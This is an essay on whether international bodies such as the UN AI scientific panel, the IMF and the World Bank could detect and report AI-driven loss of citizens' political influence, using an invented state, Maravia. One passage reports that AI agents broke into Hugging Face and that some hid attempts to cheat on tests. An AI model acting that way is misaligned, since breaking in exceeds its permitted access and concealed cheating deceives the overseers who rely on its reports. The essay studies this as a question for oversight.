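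Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, say that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human agency. They propose studying decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They would measure the size of the smallest such groups and how many of their members are human.

Suppose Maravia has a five-member welfare appeals board that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten possible minimal winning coalitions. In year 0, all ten are entirely human. By year 15, AI systems hold three of the seats, so no coalition can win without an AI vote, and one of the ten contains no humans.

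A count like this works only if the formal rules describe who really decides. Moon and Boudreaux also describe *agenda control*, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who vote. If Maravia kept five humans on its board but let an AI system decide which appeals they see and which remedies they may choose from, a count of the board's members would show no change.

### Measuring responsiveness directly

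A more direct approach is to compare how often a government adopts proposals that most people support with how often it adopts proposals that few support. If opinion matters, popular proposals should succeed more often. Researchers estimate the relationship with an equation:

policy = α + β(public support) + error

Policy is 1 if the government adopts the proposal and 0 if it does not. The slope, β, measures responsiveness, and α shows whether the government tends to do more or less than the public wants.

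Gilens and Benjamin Page made this approach famous in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded whether the change took place within four years.

Gilens and Page found that middle-income support, taken alone, strongly predicted policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the views of better-off people and of interest groups, the coefficient dropped to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the better-off. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

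If average citizens in the United States already had almost no influence, a measure of that influence would be of little use for detecting disempowerment there, because AI could not cause a visible fall.

But the result may be a product of the method. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that middle-income and better-off people mostly want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78 even after a correction for survey error, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Bashir simulated data with the same correlation and gave middle-income people a true coefficient of about 0.4. In more than 20% of trials, the method estimated their influence as essentially zero. In the original data, middle-income people got their way roughly as often as the better-off when the two groups disagreed.

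Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a problem with another of Gilens's methods, which was limited to proposals where support differed between income groups by more than 10 percentage points. The method mixes proposals that rich people like better with proposals that poor people like better. Policy follows poor people's support within each set, but this pattern can vanish when researchers combine the sets, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

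Suppose each 10-point increase in support among poor people raises a proposal's chance of adoption by 10 points, but proposals that rich people like better start 20 points ahead. If those proposals average 40% support among poor people, and the ones poor people like better average 60%, both sets succeed equally often on average, and poor people's views seem not to matter. Enns showed that the same method would imply that American policy ignored both women and Democrats.

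The data can show whether policy responds to the public as a whole, and Enns found that it did, about as much as it responded to organised business interests. He does not claim to have shown that policy responds to every group, because even with a correction for the paradox, his simulations made both rich and poor appear influential when policymakers listened to only one of them.

This keeps the method usable for most of what a monitoring body would need, and Bashir's figures provide a rough baseline. Changes happened 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured them, and still happened 23% of the time when neither middle-income nor better-off people did, a gap of 24 points.

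Suppose Maravia starts with the same gap and it halves to 12 points over fifteen years. If the body had 100 popular and 100 unpopular proposals from each end of that period, the margin of error on the change would be about 18 points, so the body could not rule out chance. It would need about 220 of each kind from each end. Gilens and Page had about 80 proposals a year at all levels of support, so collecting 440 would take more than five years, and the body would wait up to four more years for the outcomes of the last ones. A regression using proposals at every level of support would need fewer of them, but the body would still have to wait for the outcomes.

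The method also cannot show who gained the influence that the public lost. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since it still seemed to him that rich people rule. Enns agreed that influence probably differs greatly between the 90th percentile and the very top, but the surveys do not cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two Californian schoolteachers might earn together. In Maravia, the same surveys would miss the owners of AI companies.

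People can get what they want from a government by coincidence, without influencing it. Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where middle-income and rich Americans differ, policy ends up about where it would if the government represented only the middle class. An AI-run ministry would score well on measures of how closely policy matches public opinion if its goals happened to match that opinion, or if it had shaped the opinion itself. The public's lack of influence would show only when people came to want something else.

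Pollsters also ask mostly about proposals already under discussion, rather than everything people might want. One of Gelman's readers suspected that few proposals get that far without support from some of the richest 1%. If AI advisers drew up Maravia's proposals, surveys would cover only what the advisers had put forward. The government could adopt the most popular of these and look highly responsive, even if the public would have preferred something the advisers left out.

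## What today's international AI bodies are allowed and able to see

Several of today's main AI bodies study parts of gradual disempowerment, though states set up none of them to look for it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has the broadest remit, which is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

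### Who appoints the Panel and who pays for it

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the Panel's rules. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 candidates, giving some weight to member states' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term.

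The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's appointments on 12 February 2026, calling the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

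The United States could not stop the appointments, even though its companies are among the leaders in AI. The Panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese and two German members.

Members can also have ties that matter more than their nationality. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Another member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. If company owners gained the influence that citizens lost, their employees would have a stake in the Panel's conclusions. The disclosure rule lets readers see such ties but does not remove them.

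The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI no budget of its own. It asks the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, as long as the contributions are public. In the Panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The UN's regular funding is hardly more secure. On the day the report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their dues in full and on time.

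Premise 3, that monitoring bodies rely on their members, is therefore true of funding. But the Panel's report lists only 21 people in the secretariat, nine of them rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. Two or three governments that still wanted to know about disempowerment could probably fund a body of that size, even if most others had lost interest.

Those governments could not protect the Panel from a hostile majority in the Assembly. The resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, before the current members' terms end in February 2029. A Panel that had just published a finding about several large member states would face new opposition in that review.

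In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns that bodies that fail to balance the two lose authority and decline. The Panel's members may therefore hold back a politically damaging finding without any government asking them to.

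### Permission to publish

Governments have no formal say over what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes, so premise 3 is false for the Panel on this point. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, co-chair Yoshua Bengio contrasted this arrangement at the launch of the July report with the political wrangling over the executive summaries of the UN's climate panel.

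The experts still have to agree with one another. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, called the July report "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Under the written rule, the report only has to represent a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The difference could decide whether a finding stays in a report. Suppose each of the 40 members independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of objecting to a sentence about a named state. If one objection is enough to remove the sentence, it has a 45% chance of staying in (0.98 to the power of 40). If removing it takes a majority, it is almost certain to stay. At the appointment vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

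The resolution also requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs repeatedly cited this rule when journalists asked why they had made no recommendations. One journalist objected that climate scientists had described a problem for decades without telling governments what to do, and that this approach had not worked. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence, and that the UN had created a separate forum for governments to discuss policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

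A finding of disempowerment would not break this rule, because a statement such as "Voters in Country A can no longer change welfare policy" describes a condition without recommending anything. But Bengio drew the line between facts and preferences, and deciding which kinds of human influence matter partly depends on preference. Country A could argue that the Panel had presented a political judgement as science. The Panel could answer that objection more easily if it reported something narrower, such as how long the ministry needed to restart payments without its AI system.

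### Whether it may name a state

The resolution does not forbid the Panel from naming a state, but it does not call for assessments of individual states either. When an Indian journalist asked how her country was doing, Bengio said that the report was global and did not look at any particular country. Ressa said that the Panel's refusal to prescribe policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

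The July report names countries when it gives figures for employment or AI production, but much less often when it discusses politics. A box on deepfakes and elections describes a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" telling voters to stay away from a primary, without naming the country. It also describes a presidential election that a court annulled over digital interference, but identifies the country, Romania, only in a footnote. Elsewhere, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control, but names none of those countries.

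Romania's footnote shows that the Panel can name a member in connection with a sensitive event. But that event was already public, and a national court had ruled on it. To find disempowerment, the Panel would have to make the judgement itself, probably while the government concerned denied that it had happened.

### Working from existing research

The Panel's main weakness is in gathering information. Its mandate under the resolution is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It may set up working groups and consult outside experts, but it has no power to demand data from a government or a company, or to inspect either.

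The Panel can use any published study, including one that a government dislikes, whereas human rights committees often depend on what governments report about themselves. This partly protects the Panel from its members, but it can only use research that somebody has already done. If nobody has planted faulty decisions in a ministry's AI system to see whether officials reject them, the Panel has no results to synthesise, and it cannot send anyone to run the test.

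The available research also covers some members much better than others. The Panel reports that evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. A state outside those settings could change a great deal before the Panel had research to cite. Evidence comes late even in well-studied countries. Bengio said studies of AI and employment take a year or two, during which AI systems keep improving.

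To improve data on AI's economic and social effects, the Panel proposes updating national statistical systems and giving them more access to AI developers' data. This would fill real gaps, such as how AI affects wages and who receives the profits. It would also make the Panel, which now relies mainly on universities, more dependent on governments, because national statistical offices belong to them. The Panel would have better data, but its members could withhold it, which would put the Panel closer to the position of older monitoring bodies.

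### What the July report found

The Panel covers more of the argument for gradual disempowerment than its mandate might suggest, but it does not connect the parts. It warns that countries that rely on labour taxes could face fiscal problems if AI moves production from workers to capital owned by a few firms in a few countries. It cites one scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI can do more than about 80% of tasks. The Panel lists the future of labour taxes among the subjects that may deserve deeper study.

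This is close to premise 1, that AI makes a state depend less on its citizens. But the Panel treats the loss of tax revenue as a problem for public budgets, and does not ask whether a government that found other revenue would give less attention to the people who used to pay the taxes.

The Panel calls the concentration of power one of several "foundational threats to democratic society". It says that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability, and that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. These concerns fit the version of disempowerment in which rulers gain power. The Panel also worries about people losing control of AI agents, but it treats this as a security and engineering problem and does not consider ministers slowly losing control of their own ministries.

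Much of the democracy section is about persuasion. In one study, extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive. In a laboratory experiment, a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters' attitudes by up to 25 percentage points, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. If AI can move public opinion that far, a close match between opinion and policy is weaker evidence that a government is responding to its citizens.

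The report also has a section on "autonomy", but it mostly discusses languages in which AI works poorly, risks to children, and people who use chatbots for company or mental health advice. It describes dependence as one person's reliance on a chatbot. It leaves out collective autonomy, which is citizens' ability to make a government change course by acting together.

The Panel acknowledges this gap in its list of evidence gaps, where it says that researchers poorly understand how individual interactions with AI add up to effects on civic participation and social cohesion. Existing studies capture snapshots, such as documented harms and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory".

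A finding of gradual disempowerment would have to describe that trajectory. If researchers studied the invented state of Maravia only in year 15, they would learn that officials missed most planted errors, but not that the same offices used to catch most of them.

The Panel is well placed to fix this because it reports every year. It describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI, and its next report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If it asked the same questions each year, researchers would have a reason to repeat the same measurements. But it has not announced plans to do this, and it would depend on others to pay for the studies.

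The gap comes from a lack of funding, even from governments that are still responsive to their citizens. It is therefore little evidence for or against premise 5, that less responsive states lose the capacity to detect the process. Responsive governments could fund the research now, while the baseline can still be measured.

### What the military exclusion hides

The General Assembly limited the Panel to "the non-military domain", and the limit became stricter during negotiations. A June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), stated only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. By the 17 July draft, the limit also applied to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The Panel therefore cannot decide on its own to take up military AI.

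The limit affects security, one of the three channels through which states depend on their citizens (the others are taxes and law). The Panel cannot examine whether an army still needs soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. For example, if Maravia replaced most of its infantry with autonomous weapons, the Panel could not assess the change. Oil states never stopped needing soldiers, so past cases are least useful as a guide to this part of the argument, and new evidence would be most valuable here.

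The Panel can still examine policing, civilian surveillance, prisons, courts and welfare offices, and it has already reported on population-scale surveillance. Police are usually the first to face a protest, so a study of how far AI had replaced their judgement would cover a good part of the security channel.

The resolution does not define "non-military", so the limits of the Panel's mandate are unclear in places. The Panel seems to draw the line by who uses a technology. It lists biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups as a subject that needs more evidence, but treats the same technologies as outside its mandate where they concern the military. On that reading, a facial recognition system is within the mandate when a city police force runs it but not when an army does. France's gendarmerie and Italy's Carabinieri are military forces that do ordinary police work, so they could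 fall on either side. A government could also put a system under its defence ministry to keep it out of the Panel's reports.

Other researchers may still study what the Panel cannot. Many countries publish the size of their army and its spending on personnel, and a university could combine those figures with the Panel's work on policing and taxes. But the conclusion would be the university's, and it would lack the standing of a UN body that 117 governments voted to appoint.

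### What has come out since July

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examines the break-in that Rosenbacke described, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat on the tests, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory.

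The brief shows that the Panel can work fast and criticise a named company, including one based in the country that voted against its appointment. But the break-in had a date, a victim and a record of messages to examine. There is no comparable event when a pension ministry becomes unable to manage without its AI adviser.

The brief's definitions also suit sudden failures better than slow ones. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Maravia's officials could switch off their benefits system at any time, but in practice they never would, because they would then be unable to pay benefits for over a year. A reader applying the definition literally could conclude that Maravia had kept control.

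Ressa raised the same problem at an event in New York that day, complaining that people talk about AI risk as "either existential" or something that "doesn't really matter". Gradual disempowerment falls between the two, at least in its early stages, and a debate about killer robots is unlikely to produce the statistics that would reveal it.

Also on 21 September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. Guterres noted a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution might have the verification powers that the Panel lacks. But a capability threshold is defined by what an AI model can do, and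 a state can become dependent on a fairly ordinary model. For example, a state could depend on software that calculates pensions without that software ever crossing a threshold designed for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Panel plans further briefs, and two of the subjects it has mentioned are closer to disempowerment. One is AI in legal and judicial systems, the third channel. The other is whether instruments for governing AI work. The Panel has counted more than 40 types and says they rarely include measurement of their real-world effects. It is also ready to take on tasks from member states. A government alert to disempowerment could therefore ask it for a brief on the subject, although the Panel could draw only on existing research.

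### The other bodies

Like the Panel's reports, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the work of independent experts. Bengio led it too, and the Panel cites it repeatedly. Its discussion of human autonomy is also mainly about individuals: whether people who rely on AI think less critically, accept its mistakes too easily or become attached to AI companions. Because it shares a leader and much of its literature with the Panel's work, it is a weaker check on that work than a second body's report would normally be.

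Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models and cooperate through a network. The Panel still calls it the AI Safety Institutes Network in its report, but in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have technical skills that most ministries lack, but they use them to test models, and those tests cannot show whether officials in a particular country still overrule a model. The institutes are also part of their own governments, so to make a finding about a member country, one government's staff would have to report on another's. The Panel groups the network with other forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

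The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a database of AI incidents that draws on news reports, so it can record an incident without the consent of the state where it happened. The database could include a case like the automated system that wrongly raised debts against welfare recipients, once journalists had written about the victims. But it only records events, so it would hold nothing on a country where AI had slowly taken over the decisions and voters were content. An analyst might mistake the lack of entries for evidence that nothing was wrong.

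The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has come closest to requiring states to report on the subject. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must take measures to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, they must report on how they apply the convention. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

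Each government reports on its own conduct to a conference of the governments that have joined. Dai found that self-reporting is usual among the weaker human rights monitors. The reports must also cover the steps a government has taken, such as passing laws and setting up oversight offices. Maravia could truthfully report that it had passed a law on human oversight and hired people to carry it out, without mentioning that those people now catch only a quarter of the errors.

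## Whether member states would let a body report on them

Governments have always had reasons to suppress unwelcome findings. According to premise 4, they will have even less incentive to allow them once they answer less to their citizens. How much that matters depends on how much governments control the organisations that would publish the findings.

### How governments control international organisations

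The principal-agent account, which political scientists borrowed from economics, treats member states as principals who delegate a task to an agent, the international organisation, because it can do the task better or because other people will trust its results. But the agent knows things the principals don't, and may have aims of its own. If it pursues those aims at the principals' expense, economists call their loss an agency cost. Member states limit this loss by controlling the organisation's budget and senior appointments, and by threatening to leave. On this account, a secretariat will report disempowerment only if the members it relies on most will tolerate the report.

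The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore saw international staff as more independent. They argued that officials gain authority of their own because people see them as experts who apply impartial rules. Officials can then help decide what counts as a problem, and governments find it awkward to overrule them. Barnett and Finnemore thought this could also turn out badly, since officials can become so attached to their habits that they stop noticing when those habits fail.

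A monitoring body could miss disempowerment because its staff defer to governments or because they share a mistaken view of their own. IMF staff did both before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The IMF and its largest members

Between 2004 and 2007 the IMF gave its members few clear warnings of the coming financial crisis, and it largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and Britain. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the IMF but independent of its management, examined why in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011).

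Many staff members told the evaluators that there were limits to how much they could criticise the largest shareholders, the countries with the most votes on the IMF's board. One said, "you're owned by these governments". Several senior staff thought that strong dissent could ruin a career, and staff expected management to side with a government in any dispute. In a few cases, governments had asked the IMF to replace people on the team assigned to their country, and staff across the organisation knew about these cases.

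Staff and managers said that some large, rich countries had put overt pressure on them in this period, but that the United States had not. One staff member described the final meetings with a government as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Teams felt freer to criticise smaller countries.

The IMF also had a tool that might have helped, but did not use it on rich countries. From 2001 it ran a regular exercise to find emerging economies at risk of a crisis. The September 2007 round gave a medium or high risk rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. Some senior staff and board members suggested adding rich countries as early as 2003–04, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list. When staff built a version for rich countries and ran it on data from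 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. They designed it with hindsight, so an earlier version might have done less well.

Even so, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints were not a major factor in the IMF's failure, with the possible exception of self-censorship. The main problem was that IMF economists believed markets would discipline themselves and were in awe of the reputation of rich countries' central banks. They had plenty of data but ignored or misread much of it. Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and in 2007 the IMF still called the country's prospects "enviable". Fear of a powerful member can't explain that mistake, because Iceland is a small country.

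This therefore only partly supports premise 4, and it fits Barnett and Finnemore's account at least as well as the principal-agent one. The governments concerned also had good reason to want a warning, because the crisis harmed them badly. A body looking for disempowerment could have the same blind spots and also have members who would rather not know.

Self-censorship seems to have continued. *Staffers complain of 'undue influence' as IMF pledges safeguards* (Gold, 2022) reported that nearly one in five staff members said in an internal IMF survey that higher-ups had unduly influenced their work. A senior IMF official replied that such cases were rare, and that staff sometimes mistook ordinary disagreement between departments for undue influence. The review that contained the survey also raised a concern that staff were choosing topics for country reports to avoid offending the government.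 A report could easily miss disempowerment this way, without anyone having to delete a sentence about it.

But the same review found that some staff felt pressure to cover subjects such as climate and digitalisation in country reports, even where these mattered less, because they were important to the IMF's overall agenda. If the managers of an international body took gradual disempowerment seriously, they could press staff to cover it in the same way.

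OMFIF's *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?* (2026) examines a more recent test, the IMF's treatment of the United States in 2026. Its author, Charles Collyns, once ran the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office and has also worked for the US Treasury. The IMF delayed the start of its annual review from the usual May to the end of the year, hoping for calmer conditions. In its statement, it then criticised rising public debt, said that tariffs would lower growth, and stressed the need to protect the central bank's independence, which it had not needed to mention in earlier reviews. Collyns still found the statement muted, particularly about the harm to other countries.

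The IMF commented publicly on the institutions of its most powerful member, though in soft language. Such language would obscure a finding of disempowerment more than it obscures advice about interest rates. Economists have argued about interest rates for generations, so readers can work out what "limited room" for lower rates means. If a report said that Country A should "strengthen human oversight of automated systems", few readers would conclude that its voters could no longer change welfare policy.

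### The World Bank's altered rankings

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In October 2017 a draft of the 2018 edition put China in 85th place, down from 78th the year before. When the report came out at the end of the month, China was 78th again.

The Bank later hired lawyers to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021). They found that the Bank had been asking its members for more capital at the time and expected China to play a key role. Chinese officials had complained to the Bank's leaders several times about their country's ranking.

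Senior managers and their aides looked for ways to raise China's ranking. Adding Hong Kong's data to China's would have moved the country up to 70th, but they dropped the idea for political reasons. They also considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. In the end, a small group searched for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and moved it up seven places.

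The investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, and aides to its president had put pressure on staff. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings, according to Taiwan News. She was by then head of the IMF, whose board kept her in the job.

Machen and colleagues added that they were not implying any improper conduct by Chinese officials. Many governments complained about their rankings, and the Bank's own managers had China's data changed because they worried about its reaction. A rule against government interference would not have prevented this, since no government had to do anything improper.

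The changes also depended on finding measurements that people could reasonably dispute, and almost all measures of disempowerment would be open to such dispute. In the fictional state of Maravia, restarting benefit payments without AI would take over a year. A manager worried about Maravia's reaction might ask whether partial payments should count, and the estimate might then fall to four months. The table would lose its most alarming figure without anyone having made up a number.

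In the 2020 edition, staff altered data to lift Saudi Arabia above Jordan in a list of the countries that had improved most. Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the report measured. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because a senior manager did not believe in its reforms, although the team had checked its data and confirmed most of the reforms. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the board was involved in either change. Azerbaijan's case shows that international staff can act against a member on their own judgement, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect, and that independent staff are not necessarily accurate.

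Most of the employees the investigators interviewed feared retaliation, especially those on short-term contracts. Team members raised their concerns with the department's management only after the manager they feared had left. The full account came out in September 2021, almost four years after the China ranking, and the Bank then cancelled *Doing Business*. The scandal exposed the manipulation but also ended the measurement, which would suit a government with something to hide.

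### Azerbaijan and the Council of Europe

Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe in 2001. In 2013, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of politicians from member states' parliaments, rejected a report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan. One of the Assembly's members, Luca Volontè, a former leader of the centre-right group, allegedly received large sums from Azerbaijan to influence the vote, according to Agence Europe's *External investigative group tasked with examining allegations of corruption has its mandate*.

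In 2017 the Assembly appointed outside investigators, led by a former president of the European Court of Human Rights. ESI's *Spring cleaning* (2018) puts their report at 200 pages. DW's *'Corruptive activities' at heart of Council of Europe* (2018) reported that the investigators had "strong suspicions" that former members had engaged in corruption, and found that several current and former members had broken the Assembly's ethical rules in their dealings with Azerbaijan.

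Azerbaijan is small and could not threaten the Council's finances as the United States can threaten the UN's. But the Council let politicians accept or reject findings, and influencing some of them takes far fewer resources than withholding a large share of a budget. Somebody had already gathered and interpreted the evidence on political prisoners, so detection failed at the agreement stage. The UN's scientific panel on AI avoids this weakness because no assembly votes on its reports.

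The Council did investigate itself, and most of its members were democracies that could insist on it. But this took five years from the vote, which is too long for people in prison and would be too long for a country that was losing the ability to reverse its dependence on AI.

The public knows about the failures at the IMF, the World Bank and the Council of Europe because someone exposed them, so these cases cannot show how often pressure works undetected. They also provide little evidence about the comparison in premise 4, because some of the governments that pressured the IMF led rich countries, not autocracies. A state's leverage over a monitor seems to depend heavily on what it can offer or withhold, not only on how far it answers to its own citizens. A proper test would compare responsive and unresponsive states with similar leverage.

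### Money and the option to leave

The UN's scale of assessments sets each member's share of the regular budget, mainly by the size of its economy. The United States' share is 22% and China's is 20%. In July 2026 the UN's finance chief said the organization had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). China still owed about $430 million for the year, and the United States owed about $2 billion from previous years.

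In September the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and China paid $641 million, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Together, the payments equalled about 40% of that year's $3.45 billion budget. In October members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, and India complained that one member, which it did not name, owed more than 90% of that sum. The United States still owed the UN over $4 billion, including peacekeeping dues.

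A government that pays the UN late can influence its reporting without making any demand. UN staff know that two governments can decide whether the organisation has enough money to operate through the autumn, and may write more cautiously as a result. The Hitavada reported that the American administration was withholding money partly for ideological reasons and was also withdrawing from some UN programmes. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. When a state leaves a monitoring body, the body may lose the right to ask that state for information, as well as the state's money.

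But this leverage has limits. The General Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel over the objections of the United States, which was far behind on its dues at the time. The panel's voluntary donors could also replace a hostile member's contribution. And a state that leaves an organisation gives up its vote on what that organisation does.

The arrears are also awkward evidence for premise 4, because the largest debtor has an elected government. A state can withhold money from a monitor even when its voters can still remove its leaders. If disempowerment made governments less willing to fund monitors, it would worsen an existing problem.

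### Binding future governments

Some governments have agreed to let an international body judge them. The European Convention on Human Rights set up a commission and a court that could hear individuals' complaints against their own governments. Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), studied the 1949–50 negotiations over the Convention to find out why any government would agree to this.

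His answer was that governments wanted to bind their successors. A monitor has what he calls a sovereignty cost, because it may strike down laws that the current government likes. But if enemies of democracy later come to power, the monitor will be there to constrain them. A simple version of the argument is that a government accepts a monitor when

p × B > S

Suppose, in invented units, that a monitor is worth 100 to a state if a future government threatens democracy, and that the loss of sovereignty from accepting it is 10. A new democracy that sees a 30% chance of such a threat expects a benefit of 30, well above the loss. An old democracy that sees a 2% chance expects a benefit of only 2, so it refuses. A dictator also refuses, because the monitor would protect a system he does not want.

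The countries' positions fit this pattern closely. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted a court with compulsory powers and a right for individuals to complain. Of the seven long-established democracies, only Belgium agreed, and only late in the talks. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed at least one of the two, and Luxembourg abstained on some of the measures. Greece and Turkey, which Moravcsik did not count as stable democracies, were also opposed. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse similarly argue that mature democracies and dictatorships have less reason than new democracies to join human rights institutions that place heavy demands on their members.

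The Convention's supporters were open about their fears. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, its leading French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if there had been an international trial over the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist politician who had opposed Mussolini. When Teitgen asked this, the Communists had more voters than any other party in France.

Governments compromised by making both the court's jurisdiction and individual complaints optional, but every member later accepted both. By the time Moravcsik wrote, governments were routinely changing their laws or paying compensation after losing a case. Britain, which had opposed compulsory powers, promised at once to comply when the court ruled against its ban on gay people in the armed forces.

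The best reply to premise 4 is that if governments that still answer to their citizens set up a monitor now, it might survive later governments that want to get rid of it. It could start out weak, as long as it could grow stronger.

The precedent, however, comes from one negotiation among about 15 governments. The court also gained its authority mostly in countries that stayed democratic, where voters, judges and opposition parties could punish a government for ignoring it. Moravcsik argues that international rules work partly as a signal that rouses opposition when a government breaks them. People in a disempowered state might notice the signal but be unable to do much about it.

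The drafters of 1950 also feared rivals they could identify, who would first have to take office. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a change of government, so the ministers who founded the monitor could become the ones it ought to report on. They could weaken it a little each year without deciding to abolish it.

Moravcsik's theory also suggests that the countries that most need monitoring would resist it. The leading AI companies are in the United States, a long-established democracy, and China, a one-party state, and he expects both kinds of government to resist a binding monitor. The 22-country declaration of September 2026 on human control of AI is not evidence against him, because he expects established democracies to support declarations that do not bind them. A better test would be whether any of the 22 governments let an outside body plant faulty decisions in the AI systems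 of its ministries.

AI could still change the calculation for an old democracy. If its government put the chance of an unresponsive successor at 20% rather than 2%, the expected benefit in the invented example would rise from 2 to 20, and the monitor would be worth accepting. But governments have to become worried early, because they may have begun to benefit from the danger by the time it is obvious.

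### What the monitor would need to survive

The body would first need money that its members could not withdraw. Members that pay every year can punish an unwelcome report by withholding the next payment. Founding governments could instead provide an endowment once, while they were still willing. If the body cost $10 million a year (an invented figure) and its investments earned 3% after inflation, it would need about $333 million, less than half of what the United States owes the UN's regular budget for 2026 alone. An endowed body would not have to ask members for more capital, as the World Bank was doing in 2017, but it would still need a rule against selling advice to the countries it assesses.

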